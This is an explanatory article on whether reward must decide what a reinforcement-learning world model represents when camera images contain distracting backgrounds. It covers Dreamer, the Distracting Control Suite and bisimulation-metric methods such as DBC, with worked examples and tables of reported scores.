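# Visual distractors and whether reward must decide what a world model represents

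## World models, reward and irrelevant detail

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Reward is a number that the task's designer assigns to each step. A model-free agent learns which actions to take directly from reward. Other agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's situation will change when it acts, and use it to simulate the results of different actions. If such an agent sees through a camera, much of each image may be irrelevant to its task. Researchers disagree about whether reward must determine which parts of the image the model represents.

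The usual formal description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future. The agent has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

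Cheetah Run is a task in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies, in which a two-legged figure moves in a vertical plane. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), its state is 17 numbers (positions and velocities), an action is six numbers, and the reward grows in proportion to forward speed up to 10 metres per second. Rewards in the suite lie between 0 and 1, so a cheetah at 5 metres per second earns 0.5 per step. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) put grayscale clips of driving cars behind the cheetah and gave the agent colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each frame is then 12,288 numbers, most of which come from the traffic video.

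An encoder is the network that turns such an image into a short vector. One frame does not show how fast the cheetah is moving, so the agent combines this vector with a memory of earlier images and actions. The result is the latent state, which the world model makes its predictions on.

### How Dreamer trains its model

Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and his collaborators have developed since 2019, and most of the work on distractors either builds on it or competes with it. Write $x_t$ for the image at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $r_t$ for the reward and $z_t$ for the latent state. Training maximises

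$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ln q(x_t \mid z_t) + \ln q(r_t \mid z_t) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t)\,\|\,q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

The term $\ln q(x_t \mid z_t)$ is high when a decoder network can reconstruct the image from the latent state, and its negative is the reconstruction loss. Similarly, $\ln q(r_t \mid z_t)$ is high when the model can predict the reward from the latent state, and its negative is the reward prediction loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, compares the latent state that the model infers using the new image with the one it predicts from only the previous latent state and action. Subtracting this divergence, weighted by $\beta$, favours latent states that the model could have predicted.

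The image reconstruction term can far outweigh the reward term. With the unit-variance Gaussian likelihoods that Fu and colleagues use for both, each term is half the squared error, up to a constant. An error of 0.1 on all 12,288 image values, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds about 61 to the loss, while a reward prediction that is off by 1, the whole range of the reward, adds 0.5. The reconstruction term gives a pixel of the cheetah's leg the same weight as a pixel of a passing car. As a result, according to *MuDreamer* (2024), all information about the image has to pass through the model's hidden state.

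A loss shapes the encoder only if it sends the encoder gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a network's weights. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, whose encoder receives gradients from reconstruction, reward and value prediction, and a small predictor of whether the episode continues. The KL term comes in two copies. One copy, with weight 1, trains the predictor and holds the encoder's current output fixed, so its gradients can reach the encoder only through the memory of earlier frames. The other, with weight 0.1, pulls the encoder's output towards the prediction. Both copies switch off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). The loss for the actor, the network that picks actions, changes only the actor's own weights. The actor learns from sequences of latent states that the model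 predicts, so it cannot use anything in the image that the latent state lacks.

Engineers can cut any of these paths with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes numbers forward but blocks the training signal from flowing back. For example, some of the models compared in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) have a decoder behind a stop-gradient, so it produces pictures for people to look at without influencing the latent state.

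Reward thus partly shapes DreamerV3's encoder, but not the encoder in the newer Dreamer 4. According to *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), Dreamer 4 first trains a network to compress video frames by reconstruction, without actions or rewards. It then freezes that network and trains a second one to predict the first network's outputs.

### Three senses of "relevant"

Fu and colleagues call a feature relevant if the agent needs it to predict the best action. This takes more information than predicting the reward. In their example of a humanoid moving forward, the centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but the best action may depend on the whole pose. On Cheetah Run, forward speed alone determines the reward, so a latent state containing only that speed would predict the reward perfectly without recording where the legs are. The difference shrinks if the model must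 predict rewards many steps ahead, because speed half a second from now depends on what the legs are doing now. This is one argument for training on the value function, the expected sum of future rewards, though Fu and colleagues warn that it can be an unstable training target because agents usually learn it partly from their own estimates.

Controllability is a different matter again. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, keep whatever the agent can control, such as an object that a robot arm can push, together with whatever affects its control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. No reward appears in that definition. The cheetah controls how far along the track it has run, yet neither its reward nor its best action depends on the distance. (The 17 numbers omit horizontal position because the physics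 is the same everywhere on the track.)

The last two rows of this table are invented variations on the task; the others describe it as it stands.

| Feature | Needed to predict this step's reward | Needed to choose the best action | Controllable by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Joint angles | no | yes | yes |
| Distance covered | no | no | yes |
| Cars in the video | no | no | no |
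| Brightness of the video, if it paid a bonus | yes | no | no |
| A headwind, if the simulator had one | no | yes | no |

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards like the brightness bonus, so the example is less contrived than it looks. Uncontrolled variation in the reward slows learning, and they identified conditions under which an agent can remove that variation and learn from the rest of the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, give a household example. Someone opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares a bird away, while a plane crosses the sky. The person can control the curtain, which affects the reward, and the bird, which does not. The weather affects the reward but can't be controlled, and the plane can't be controlled and doesn't affect the reward.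 They argue that the best plan depends on the curtain alone, which holds because the weather only adds to or subtracts from the reward. A driver can't control a traffic light either, but Wang and colleagues cite it as something an agent cannot safely ignore.

Jha and colleagues use the same two-way grid. They re-encode the frozen latent into four groups, pass the action to two of them, and predict the reward from two.

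### The exogenous block MDP

The formal setting for most theory about distractors comes from Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. In an exogenous block MDP the hidden state of the world has two parts, $s$ and $e$, whose transitions separate:

$$p(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(e' \mid e)$$

The action appears only in the first factor. For the cheetah, $s$ is the body and $e$ is the current position in the driving clip, which plays at its own pace however the joints move. The starting values of $s$ and $e$ must also be independent. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes in its definition that $e$ does not affect the reward. The "block" condition adds that each image can come from only one hidden state, so in principle an encoder can recover $s$ exactly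 from the image. A single frame of Cheetah Run fails this condition because it does not show speed, but a short sequence of frames can fix that.

Separating the factors matters because their numbers of states multiply. If the cheetah had 1,000 distinguishable states and the clip 1,000 frames, an agent that didn't separate them would face a million combinations and have to learn to run again for each frame of traffic. Efroni and colleagues show that several earlier methods have this problem when the background has its own dynamics. For example, these methods create a separate abstract state for every arrangement of the ducks on a pond beside the agent's path.

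*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) notes that one environment can have several valid factorizations. Putting the whole world into $s$ and leaving $e$ empty satisfies the equation, so a method must also look for the smallest $s$ that works. Even the smallest $s$ can hold more than the task needs. For example, distance covered depends on the agent's actions, so it can't go in $e$, and a reward-free definition of $s$ gives no reason to drop it.

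### Four kinds of distractor

A distractor can change only between episodes, like a photograph behind the cheetah. It can change unpredictably, like random noise resampled every frame. It can change predictably, like the driving video, where a car on the left now will be a little further along in the next frame. Or the agent's own actions can cause it, as with the startled bird or the dust a cheetah would kick up in a more detailed simulation.

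These differences determine which training losses push a world model to discard a distractor. A reconstruction loss doesn't push it to discard any of them. A loss that favours predictable content, like Dreamer's KL term, pushes it to discard fresh noise, but has much less effect on a photograph or smooth traffic. Wang and colleagues point out that methods that keep whatever helps predict the future may also keep people moving in the background. A loss based on the agent's actions can lead the model to discard the photograph, the noise and the traffic, but the model tends to keep the dust. Only a signal about the task itself pushes it to discard the dust.

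How easily a detail can be discarded in principle is a poor guide to how much difficulty it causes in practice. Luo and colleagues tested model-free agents on the Control Suite and found that grayscale video added little difficulty, while per-frame Gaussian noise on the pixels remained hard.

### Three claims about reward

Reward can enter an agent's training in several places. Its gradients can shape the encoder. It can train a separate predictor that reads a finished latent state and tells the agent which outcomes to seek, which any agent needs before it can do a task. And it can steer the agent towards some experiences and away from others, so that the model learns from different data. Most arguments about whether reward must shape a world model concern the first route, and they run together three claims:

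- The formation claim: without reward, no useful world model forms at all.
- The content claim: a model may form without reward, but reward has to decide what it represents.
- The signal claim: something has to tell the model what to keep, and reward is one candidate among others.

One good model that learned without reward gradients is enough to refute the formation claim. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 models on experience that agents gathered for intrinsic rewards such as curiosity, and blocked task-reward gradients from the world model. They then froze the models and trained task policies on their predictions. On 25 Control Suite tasks, with joint readings as input, many of these agents matched agents that had trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a survival game that the agents saw as images, the best reached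 51% of the task-trained score. These results count against the formation claim, but they don't test the content claim because the experiments had no driving videos.

The formation claim also interests people who ask whether training on reward produces agents with internal models and the ability to plan. Keller and colleagues cite recent theory linking sufficiently general goal-directed behaviour to an implicit world model, under formal assumptions about the goals and environments. Dreamer cannot settle that question because its designers built in the world model and train it largely by reconstruction. If reward only filters what an agent's model represents, it can explain the model's content but not why the agent has one.

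Some researchers argue outright that reward must decide what a world model represents. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) says that DreamerPro, a variant of Dreamer that does not reconstruct images, "cannot learn task-relevant information" because reward does not inform its representation. This is a strong claim, and an agent that learned its encoder without reward, ignored distractors such as traffic and still performed well would refute it. Fu and colleagues hold the milder view that reconstruction captures too much and reward prediction too little, so a method has to combine them carefully. Reward is also an unreliable filter where it is scarce. Efroni and colleagues observe that bisimulation, which groups states by the rewards they lead to, merges every state into one when the reward is the same everywhere.

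Methods that filter by action support the signal claim. Lamb and colleagues train a network to infer an action from the image before it and an image some steps later. They report that this recovers the position of a robot arm under changing lights and backgrounds, without any reward. *CF-JEPA* (2026) also works without reward, by splitting the latent state into a part that responds to actions and a part that changes on its own. The paper acknowledges that this split could not handle something that directly hides the task from view.

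In its loose form, the signal claim is hard to dispute, because any learner that discards part of its input must use some criterion. The exception would be a network large enough to represent both the cheetah and the traffic, which would need no filter. Fu and colleagues found that Dreamer's score with the video background rose with model size but stayed far below its score on a plain background.

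## Agents that reconstruct their input fail on moving backgrounds (2018–2021)

By 2020, the best methods on the simulated tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite learned about as well and as quickly from images as from the true positions and velocities. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) attribute this to random cropping, which trains the network on slightly shifted copies of each image. The lighting, background and camera view stayed the same, so every change in the image came from something that mattered to the task. A model that reproduced the whole image was therefore reproducing roughly what the agent needed, and a high score did not show whether the agent could ignore irrelevant changes.

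### The first tests with natural video

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that the standard benchmarks were too simple. They pointed out that the source code of some Atari 2600 games takes up less than 100 kilobytes, while a standard stereo camera on a robot produces over 10 megabytes of data per second. They chose 16 Atari games, mostly with black backgrounds, and replaced every black pixel with the pixel at the same position in a video of driving cars. The videos came from Kinetics, a large collection of videos of human actions. Consecutive game frames used consecutive video frames, so the cars moved smoothly.

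They then trained four standard model-free algorithms (PPO, A2C, ACKTR and DQN) on the games with and without the videos. In some games the policy failed completely, and in others the score dropped only a little. For four games they also tested a background of random noise, resampled every frame. Agents did best on plain black, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR scored almost as well with noise as without it but collapsed with video. In Beam Rider, every algorithm failed with both noise and video. The video was more predictable than the noise, so an unpredictable background can't be the only cause of the damage.

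Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on four simulated bodies from the MuJoCo physics engine, replacing the floor with video. The scores barely changed. They suspected that the agents weren't using the image at all, so they replaced all of it with noise. PPO and A2C learned policies that were just as good. The agents had learned open-loop control, a pattern of movement that works without looking. Zhang and colleagues left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended the pure-noise test as a check on other tasks. Unless a task requires vision, an agent that keeps its score when a distractor appears hasn't shown that it can filter the distractor out.

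### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone and colleagues built a more systematic benchmark from six Control Suite tasks: Ball in Cup Catch, Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Finger Spin, Reacher Easy and Walker Walk. They left the physics alone and changed only the images, in three ways:

- Camera: a scale from 0 to 1 sets how far the camera can stray from its usual position. At 0.1 it can move up to 9 degrees around and above the body, roll by up to 9 degrees, and sit at 0.95 to 1.15 times its usual distance. At 1 the limits are 90 degrees and 0.5 to 2.5 times the distance.
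- Colour: another scale from 0 to 1 sets how far each colour channel of every object can move from its original value.
- Background: videos from DAVIS 2017, a dataset built for separating objects from their surroundings, replace the sky. The number of different videos, up to 60, sets the difficulty.

Each distraction has a static and a dynamic setting. In the static setting, the camera position, colours and video frame stay fixed for the whole episode. In the dynamic setting, the camera and colours drift at random and the video plays, reversing direction at either end to avoid sudden cuts.

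The agents were soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside an estimate of future reward, and QT-Opt, which has no policy network and searches for the action with the highest estimate. Stone and colleagues ran each with and without random cropping. They used two cropping methods, RAD, which uses a single crop of each image, and DrQ, which averages over two. In all of these agents, the encoder learns only from errors in the estimate of future reward, not from reconstructing images.

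Stone and colleagues first trained the agents on clean images and then added one distraction at a time. The best methods lost half their score at a camera scale of 0.2 or a colour scale of 0.6. Changing the background hurt performance much more. When they blended an unseen video into the original sky, the best methods lost half their score before the video made up a tenth of the mixture.

Training with distractions helped with backgrounds, helped somewhat with camera movement and did not help with colour. Agents trained with more background videos scored lower on those videos and higher on unseen ones, until the gains levelled off.

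The full benchmark combines all three distractions. The easy version uses four videos and sets the camera and colour scales to 0.1, and the medium version uses eight videos and sets both scales to 0.2. This table gives average scores out of 1,000 over the six tasks after 500,000 simulator steps.

| Setting | SAC | SAC with cropping (RAD) | QT-Opt | QT-Opt with cropping (RAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
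| Clean | 265 | 836 | 372 | 820 |
| Easy, static | 94 | 182 | 149 | 317 |
| Easy, dynamic | 98 | 270 | 118 | 343 |
| Medium, static | 76 | 113 | 109 | 165 |
| Medium, dynamic | 86 | 89 | 87 | 103 |

In the medium dynamic setting (the last row), agents barely beat a "blind" baseline that Stone and colleagues ran with the camera facing away from the task. QT-Opt and SAC did equally well on clean images, but QT-Opt was well ahead in the easy distraction settings. A ranking of methods on clean images is therefore a weak guide to which of them copes with clutter.

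Together, the distractions lower scores more than their separate effects would suggest. In the easy dynamic setting, QT-Opt with cropping kept 80% of its clean score when only the camera moved, 97% when only the colours changed and 87% when only the video played. With all three, it kept 42%, compared with the 68% expected if the losses were independent.

A moving background alone therefore does not explain why this benchmark is so hard. In the easy dynamic setting, the four cropping methods kept 63% to 87% of their clean scores when only the background video was added. With a still frame as the background, they kept only 41% to 60%, probably because an agent that sees one background frame per episode trains on far fewer different backgrounds. In *DreamerPro*, Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) considered this suite's backgrounds less challenging than the driving videos they used, because the suite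 has fewer videos and keeps the ground visible in most tasks.

### What driving videos do to Dreamer

Dreamer, which reconstructs images, has a much bigger problem with video backgrounds. *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space* (2021) reported that Dreamer failed to reach a meaningful score on any of six tasks with natural backgrounds. That same year, two other groups published Dreamer's scores with and without driving videos in the background. Fu and colleagues also tried white noise as a background.

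| Task | Source | Clean | White noise | Driving videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | Fu and colleagues | 876 | 755 | 326 |
| Hopper Stand | Fu and colleagues | 907 | 770 | 184 |
| Walker Run | Fu and colleagues | 728 | 738 | 520 |
| Cheetah Run | Deng and colleagues | 840 | – | 30 |
| Walker Run | Deng and colleagues | 737 | – | 35 |
| Finger Spin | Deng and colleagues | 559 | – | 10 |
| Reacher Easy | Deng and colleagues | 721 | – | 82 |
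| Cup Catch | Deng and colleagues | 967 | – | 88 |

Both groups found a large drop, but its size differed. On Cheetah Run, Dreamer kept 37% of its clean score in one experiment and 4% in the other. Deng and colleagues tested on different videos from those they trained on, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. When Fu and colleagues tested their driving-video agents on videos of people walking dogs, the score on Cheetah Run was 313, almost the same as before. The two experiments also used different versions of Dreamer and different weights on the reward loss, and neither isolates the cause of the gap. We can safely conclude that Dreamer does badly with driving videos, but not by how much.

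Fu and colleagues argue that Dreamer does badly on moving backgrounds because the background uses up the model's capacity. To test this, they trained Dreamer on Cheetah Run with world models of half, one and two times the usual size. On a plain background, size made almost no difference, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the task. With driving videos in the background, all three did much worse, and the score rose with each increase in size. Since the task was the same, they concluded that the extra capacity was going to the background.

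This is a good experiment, but it measures scores, not what the models represent. A larger network might cope better with cluttered images for other reasons, such as being easier to train. The reconstructions are more direct evidence. With videos behind the cheetah and the hopper, Dreamer reconstructed the background but not the outline of the body. In ManyWorld, a separate environment where the agent has to move a blue block to a goal among other coloured blocks, Dreamer's reconstructions confused a yellow distractor with the blue target. The problem persisted in the later DreamerV3, which *MuDreamer* shows reconstructing background details on three Control Suite tasks while losing the agent's body.

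A blurry body in a reconstruction shows that the decoder drew it poorly, but the latent state might still contain some information about the pose. The Dreamer agent that scored 326 on Cheetah Run must have had some of that information. In ManyWorld, the score fell only from 246 with no distractors to 217 with two, even though the reconstructions confused the blocks.

Two smaller results from Fu and colleagues fit the capacity explanation well. First, white noise did much less damage than video, and none on Walker Run. A small latent state can't store a new random pattern for every frame, so the decoder can do little better than draw a uniform grey. With traffic videos, any added detail lowers the loss. Second, Dreamer did worse with fewer videos in a comparison of 16, 64 and 737 clips. Fu and colleagues suggested that a model with only a few clips might focus on memorising them. If the problem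 were simply that varied scenes are hard to interpret, Dreamer should have done best with 16 clips.

### The arithmetic of the pixel loss

An invented example shows how a background can dominate training. Suppose that the animal covers 3% of the 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 colour image, which is about 369 values, and the background covers the other 11,919. Suppose also that the model's squared error is 0.02 on every value. Each value adds half its squared error to the loss, so

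$$\text{background: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times 11{,}919\times 0.02 \approx 119 \text{ nats}, \qquad \text{animal: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times 369\times 0.02 \approx 3.7 \text{ nats}.$$

If the reward prediction is off by 0.1, the reward term is half of 0.01, or 0.005 nats.

In this example, drawing the animal perfectly would lower the loss by 3.7 nats, the same amount as improving the background by about 3%. The model can therefore gain far more by improving its drawing of the cars in the background than by drawing the animal perfectly.

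Fu and colleagues measured how much of the image the video replaced: 83% on Cheetah Run, 77% on Hopper and 63% on Walker. Walker Run also lost the smallest share of its score, but Hopper Stand lost more than Cheetah Run, so the area replaced doesn't fully explain the losses. The imbalance between the image loss and the reward loss also appears in these real tasks. Fu and colleagues' own method splits the latent state into a task part and a distractor part, and on Cheetah Run they had to multiply a reward-based loss by 20,000 to match the size of the reconstruction loss. In the invented example, the ratio between the background term and the reward term is about 24,000.

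This arithmetic doesn't mean that a model must leave out the animal. The total size of a term matters less than how much the model can reduce it with its capacity, and the cheetah is simple enough to describe with 17 numbers. A model with enough capacity would draw both the animal and the cars. A model with too little capacity has to leave something out, and this loss provides very little incentive to leave out the cars.

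### Would a louder reward help?

In their experiments with driving videos, Deng and colleagues multiplied the reward loss by 1,000 for every agent, including Dreamer, to encourage the models to extract task-relevant information. In the invented example, this would raise the reward term from 0.005 to 5 nats, which is more than the animal contributes to the pixel loss. Dreamer still scored 30 on Cheetah Run with this larger weight.

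Part of the reason may be that a failing agent gets very little reward. An episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps, so a score of 30 is an average reward of 0.03 per step. If the reward were spread evenly, a model that always predicted zero would have a reward loss of only $1{,}000 \times 0.03^2/2 = 0.45$ nats per step, even with the extra weight. The model can't learn much about the cheetah's legs from the reward loss until the cheetah starts to run, and the agent won't learn to make it run until the model represents its legs.

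This result is evidence against the simplest version of the content claim, that a strong enough reward signal is sufficient to determine what the model represents, but not against the more careful version, that reward has to play some part.

### Reward-trained agents also get worse

Even if Dreamer fails because it reconstructs everything, it doesn't follow that reward should decide what the model represents, because agents without reconstruction also did badly with distractors. In the Distracting Control Suite, the agents had no reconstruction loss and only reward trained their encoders, yet QT-Opt with cropping scored 820 on clean images and 103 in the medium dynamic setting. In the 2018 tests, PPO, A2C, ACKTR and DQN also learned from reward, and with driving videos they failed outright in some games.

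Reward was a weak training signal even without distractors. On clean images, SAC scored 265 without random cropping and 836 with it. Cropping adds no information about reward, but it builds in the designer's knowledge that shifting the picture by a few pixels doesn't change what the agent should do. This slightly supports the signal claim. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues also had agents uncover an image piece by piece in order to classify it, and A2C and ACKTR did much worse when the small three-layer network was replaced with the much deeper ResNet-18.

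Some of the decline in the Distracting Control Suite has little to do with filtering, though. When the camera moves, the cheetah's body looks different in every frame, so even an agent that ignores the background has to learn that the same pose can look many different ways. A fairer comparison with Dreamer uses only the results where the background alone changed. With videos playing behind them, the reward-trained agents kept 63% to 87% of their scores, while Dreamer kept 4% or 37% on Cheetah Run. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks, videos and training lengths differed.

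Dreamer and the reward-trained agents seem to fail for different reasons. Dreamer did worse with fewer videos, while the agents of Stone and colleagues did better on their training videos when there were fewer of them. Noise barely hurt Dreamer, but it hurt the reward-trained agents in Atari, and the model-free agents of Luo and colleagues did worse with noise than with grayscale video. Reward-trained agents seem to struggle with images that vary a lot, whereas Dreamer seems to struggle with images that contain a lot of detail it can learn to redraw. If that is right, fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other.

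The most direct evidence against reconstruction comes from Deng and colleagues, who trained two other agents on the same driving videos, with the same weight of 1,000 on the reward loss, but without reconstructing the image. TPC learns by contrasting its predictions with other examples, and their own agent, DreamerPro, predicts which of a set of learned clusters an image belongs to. On Cheetah Run, TPC scored 444 and DreamerPro 349, against Dreamer's 30. DreamerPro also trains on randomly shifted images, so reconstruction isn't the only difference, and each score averages just three runs. But both agents beat Dreamer by a wide margin on all six tasks.

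*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* claims that reward does not inform DreamerPro's representation, which is hard to reconcile with the reward loss in DreamerPro's training objective. Removing reconstruction helped a great deal, but all three agents had the reward loss, so their scores can't show whether that loss was necessary.

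## Judging similarity by reward with bisimulation metrics (2020–2025)

Besides serving as a prediction target, reward can define a distance between situations, called a bisimulation metric. The distance is small when two situations give similar rewards now and lead to similar situations later. An encoder then learns latent states whose distances match the metric. Two images of the same cheetah pose in front of different traffic are at distance zero, so the encoder has to give them the same latent state. Few methods give reward this much control over what an encoder keeps, so bisimulation is a good test of the claim that reward must decide what a world model represents.

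### From equivalent states to distances

Luo and colleagues trace bisimulation to concurrency theory, the branch of computer science that studies interacting processes. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig stated a version for Markov decision processes in 2003. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. Under this recursive definition, two bisimilar states produce the same rewards, with the same probabilities, whatever actions the agent takes next.

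Exact bisimilarity is brittle. Two cheetah poses whose rewards differ by 0.0001 are not bisimilar, however alike they are otherwise. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, for finite problems in 2004 and for continuous ones in 2011. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give the 2011 formula as

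$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_{a}\; (1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big)$$

The first term compares the rewards that the two states give for action $a$, and the second compares the distributions of next states that follow. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The maximum is taken over actions, so $d$ reflects the action for which the two states differ most.

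### A worked example

Take an invented task with two states, A and B. The camera can show either state in front of a red or blue wall, which changes colour on its own, so there are four possible images. The reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and every action leads to B. Let $c = 0.9$.

Start with the two images of B. Their rewards match, so the first term is zero, and both lead to further images of B. If $D$ is the distance between the two, then $D$ can be at most $0.9D$, so $D = 0$. The two images of A also give equal rewards and also lead to B, so their distance is $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$. For A and B, on any backgrounds,

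$$d(A,B) = 0.1 \times |0 - 1| + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1.$$

The wall has dropped out, and the difference between A and B remains.

Another state, C, gives reward 0 and always leads to A. A model that only had to predict the current reward could merge A and C. The metric separates them because its recursion carries information about later rewards back to earlier states, which gives $d(C,A) = 0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

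These distances also limit how much the states can differ in value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of B, A and C are 10, 9 and 8.1, and the difference in value between any two states is exactly ten times their distance. Ferns and co-authors proved that, in general, the optimal values of two states differ by at most $d/(1-c)$, as long as $c$ is no smaller than the discount factor.

Luo and colleagues prove that in any exogenous block MDP, two images of the same task state have a distance of zero, even if their backgrounds differ. Their proof pairs the possible next images so that both images in each pair again show the same task state. This works because the task state evolves in the same way regardless of the background. If the reward included a bonus for a red wall, the metric would depend on the wall's colour, even though no action could change it.

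If every reward in the example were zero, the first term would be zero for every pair. The largest distance between any two images would then be at most 0.9 times itself, so it would have to be zero. A, B and C would all merge, even though the transitions between them are unchanged. A constant reward of 1 would have the same effect. All distances in the metric come from differences in reward, so when reward doesn't vary, the metric treats everything as a distractor.

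### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Computing this distance exactly is impractical for images. The maximum runs over a continuous range of actions, and there are far too many images to compare. In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro removed the maximum by comparing only what happens under the agent's current policy, which gives an "on-policy" metric. Amy Zhang, who had also led the 2018 tests with driving videos, and her co-authors then built Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder to match such a metric. It works in five steps:

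1. The agent encodes a short stack of frames into a latent state $z$, acts, and stores the images, action and reward.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy of the batch, so that each step gets a random partner.
3. It trains the policy with SAC, whose errors in estimating future reward also send gradients to the encoder.
4. For each pair, it adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the two latent states moves closer to a target distance.
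5. It trains a dynamics model to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action.

The loss in the fourth step is

$$J = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between the two latent states, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\hat P$ is the dynamics model, and the bars mark stop-gradients. The model predicts a Gaussian distribution, and DBC uses the 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$ because it has a simple formula for Gaussians. If both predictions have the same spread, $W_2$ is the ordinary distance between their means.

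Suppose that two steps have rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, that the predicted next states are 4 apart, and that $\gamma$ is 0.99. The target is $0.3 + 0.99 \times 4 = 4.26$. If the latent states are 6 apart, the loss is $1.74^2 \approx 3.0$, and training pulls them together. (DBC leaves out the factor $1-c$, so with a discount of 0.9 the states A and B above would be 1 apart and not 0.1.)

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from merging similar states. If the encoder groups states that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, the optimal value changes by at most

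$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

With $\gamma = c = 0.9$, as in the worked example, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows an error of up to 2 when the largest possible value is 10. With both constants at 0.99, a common discount on the Control Suite, the same $\epsilon$ allows an error of up to 200, twice the largest possible value. The theorem therefore guarantees little for an encoder that is only roughly right, and any error in learning the distances weakens the guarantee further.

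The experiments ran Control Suite tasks with the original plain background, with coloured circles drifting like gas molecules, and with natural video. SLAC, an agent that learns a model by reconstructing images, generally did best on plain backgrounds. With the circles, DBC kept its score while other methods began to decline, and with natural video it scored well above them. It also beat versions that replaced its bisimulation loss with a reconstruction or contrastive loss. An encoder trained only with the circles still worked on natural video. The comparison did not include plain SAC, so it doesn't show whether the bisimulation loss improved on learning from reward alone.

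Zhang and colleagues did include SAC in a second test, in the CARLA driving simulator. The car had to drive as far as possible along a figure-of-eight highway among 20 other vehicles, with a 300-degree view from five cameras. The reward was progress along the road minus penalties for collisions and steering. DeepMDP, the other baseline in this table, trains its encoder with reward prediction and self-prediction losses. The figures are averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

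| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven (metres) | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove about 45% further than SAC, though DeepMDP's crashes were milder. The learning curves come from only three runs per method. The versions with reconstruction or contrastive losses did poorly. All three agents in the table learn from reward, so the result is stronger evidence for using reward in some form than for the bisimulation metric.

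An encoder shaped by the reward for one task may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues froze an encoder trained on Walker Walk and used it to train new policies for standing and running, with good results. They prove that this works if the new reward depends only on causes of the old one. So they expect that an encoder trained for walking would be no use for picking up objects, because it would have learned to ignore them.

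### Collapse and explosion

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, studied what happens to DBC when reward is scarce. They write the metric with separate weights, $c_R$ on the reward term and $c_T$ on the future term, and show that no two states can be further apart than

$$\frac{c_R}{1 - c_T}\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}).$$

If the reward never varies, this limit is zero, as in the worked example. On-policy metrics such as DBC's are more fragile because they depend on the reward that the current policy collects. A cheetah that hasn't yet learned to move gets a reward near zero in every pose, so the metric merges its poses even though the task rewards running. The agent then can't learn to run, because its policy can't distinguish the poses. Dreamer has a similar problem with driving videos, but reconstruction at least keeps its latent states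 distinct.

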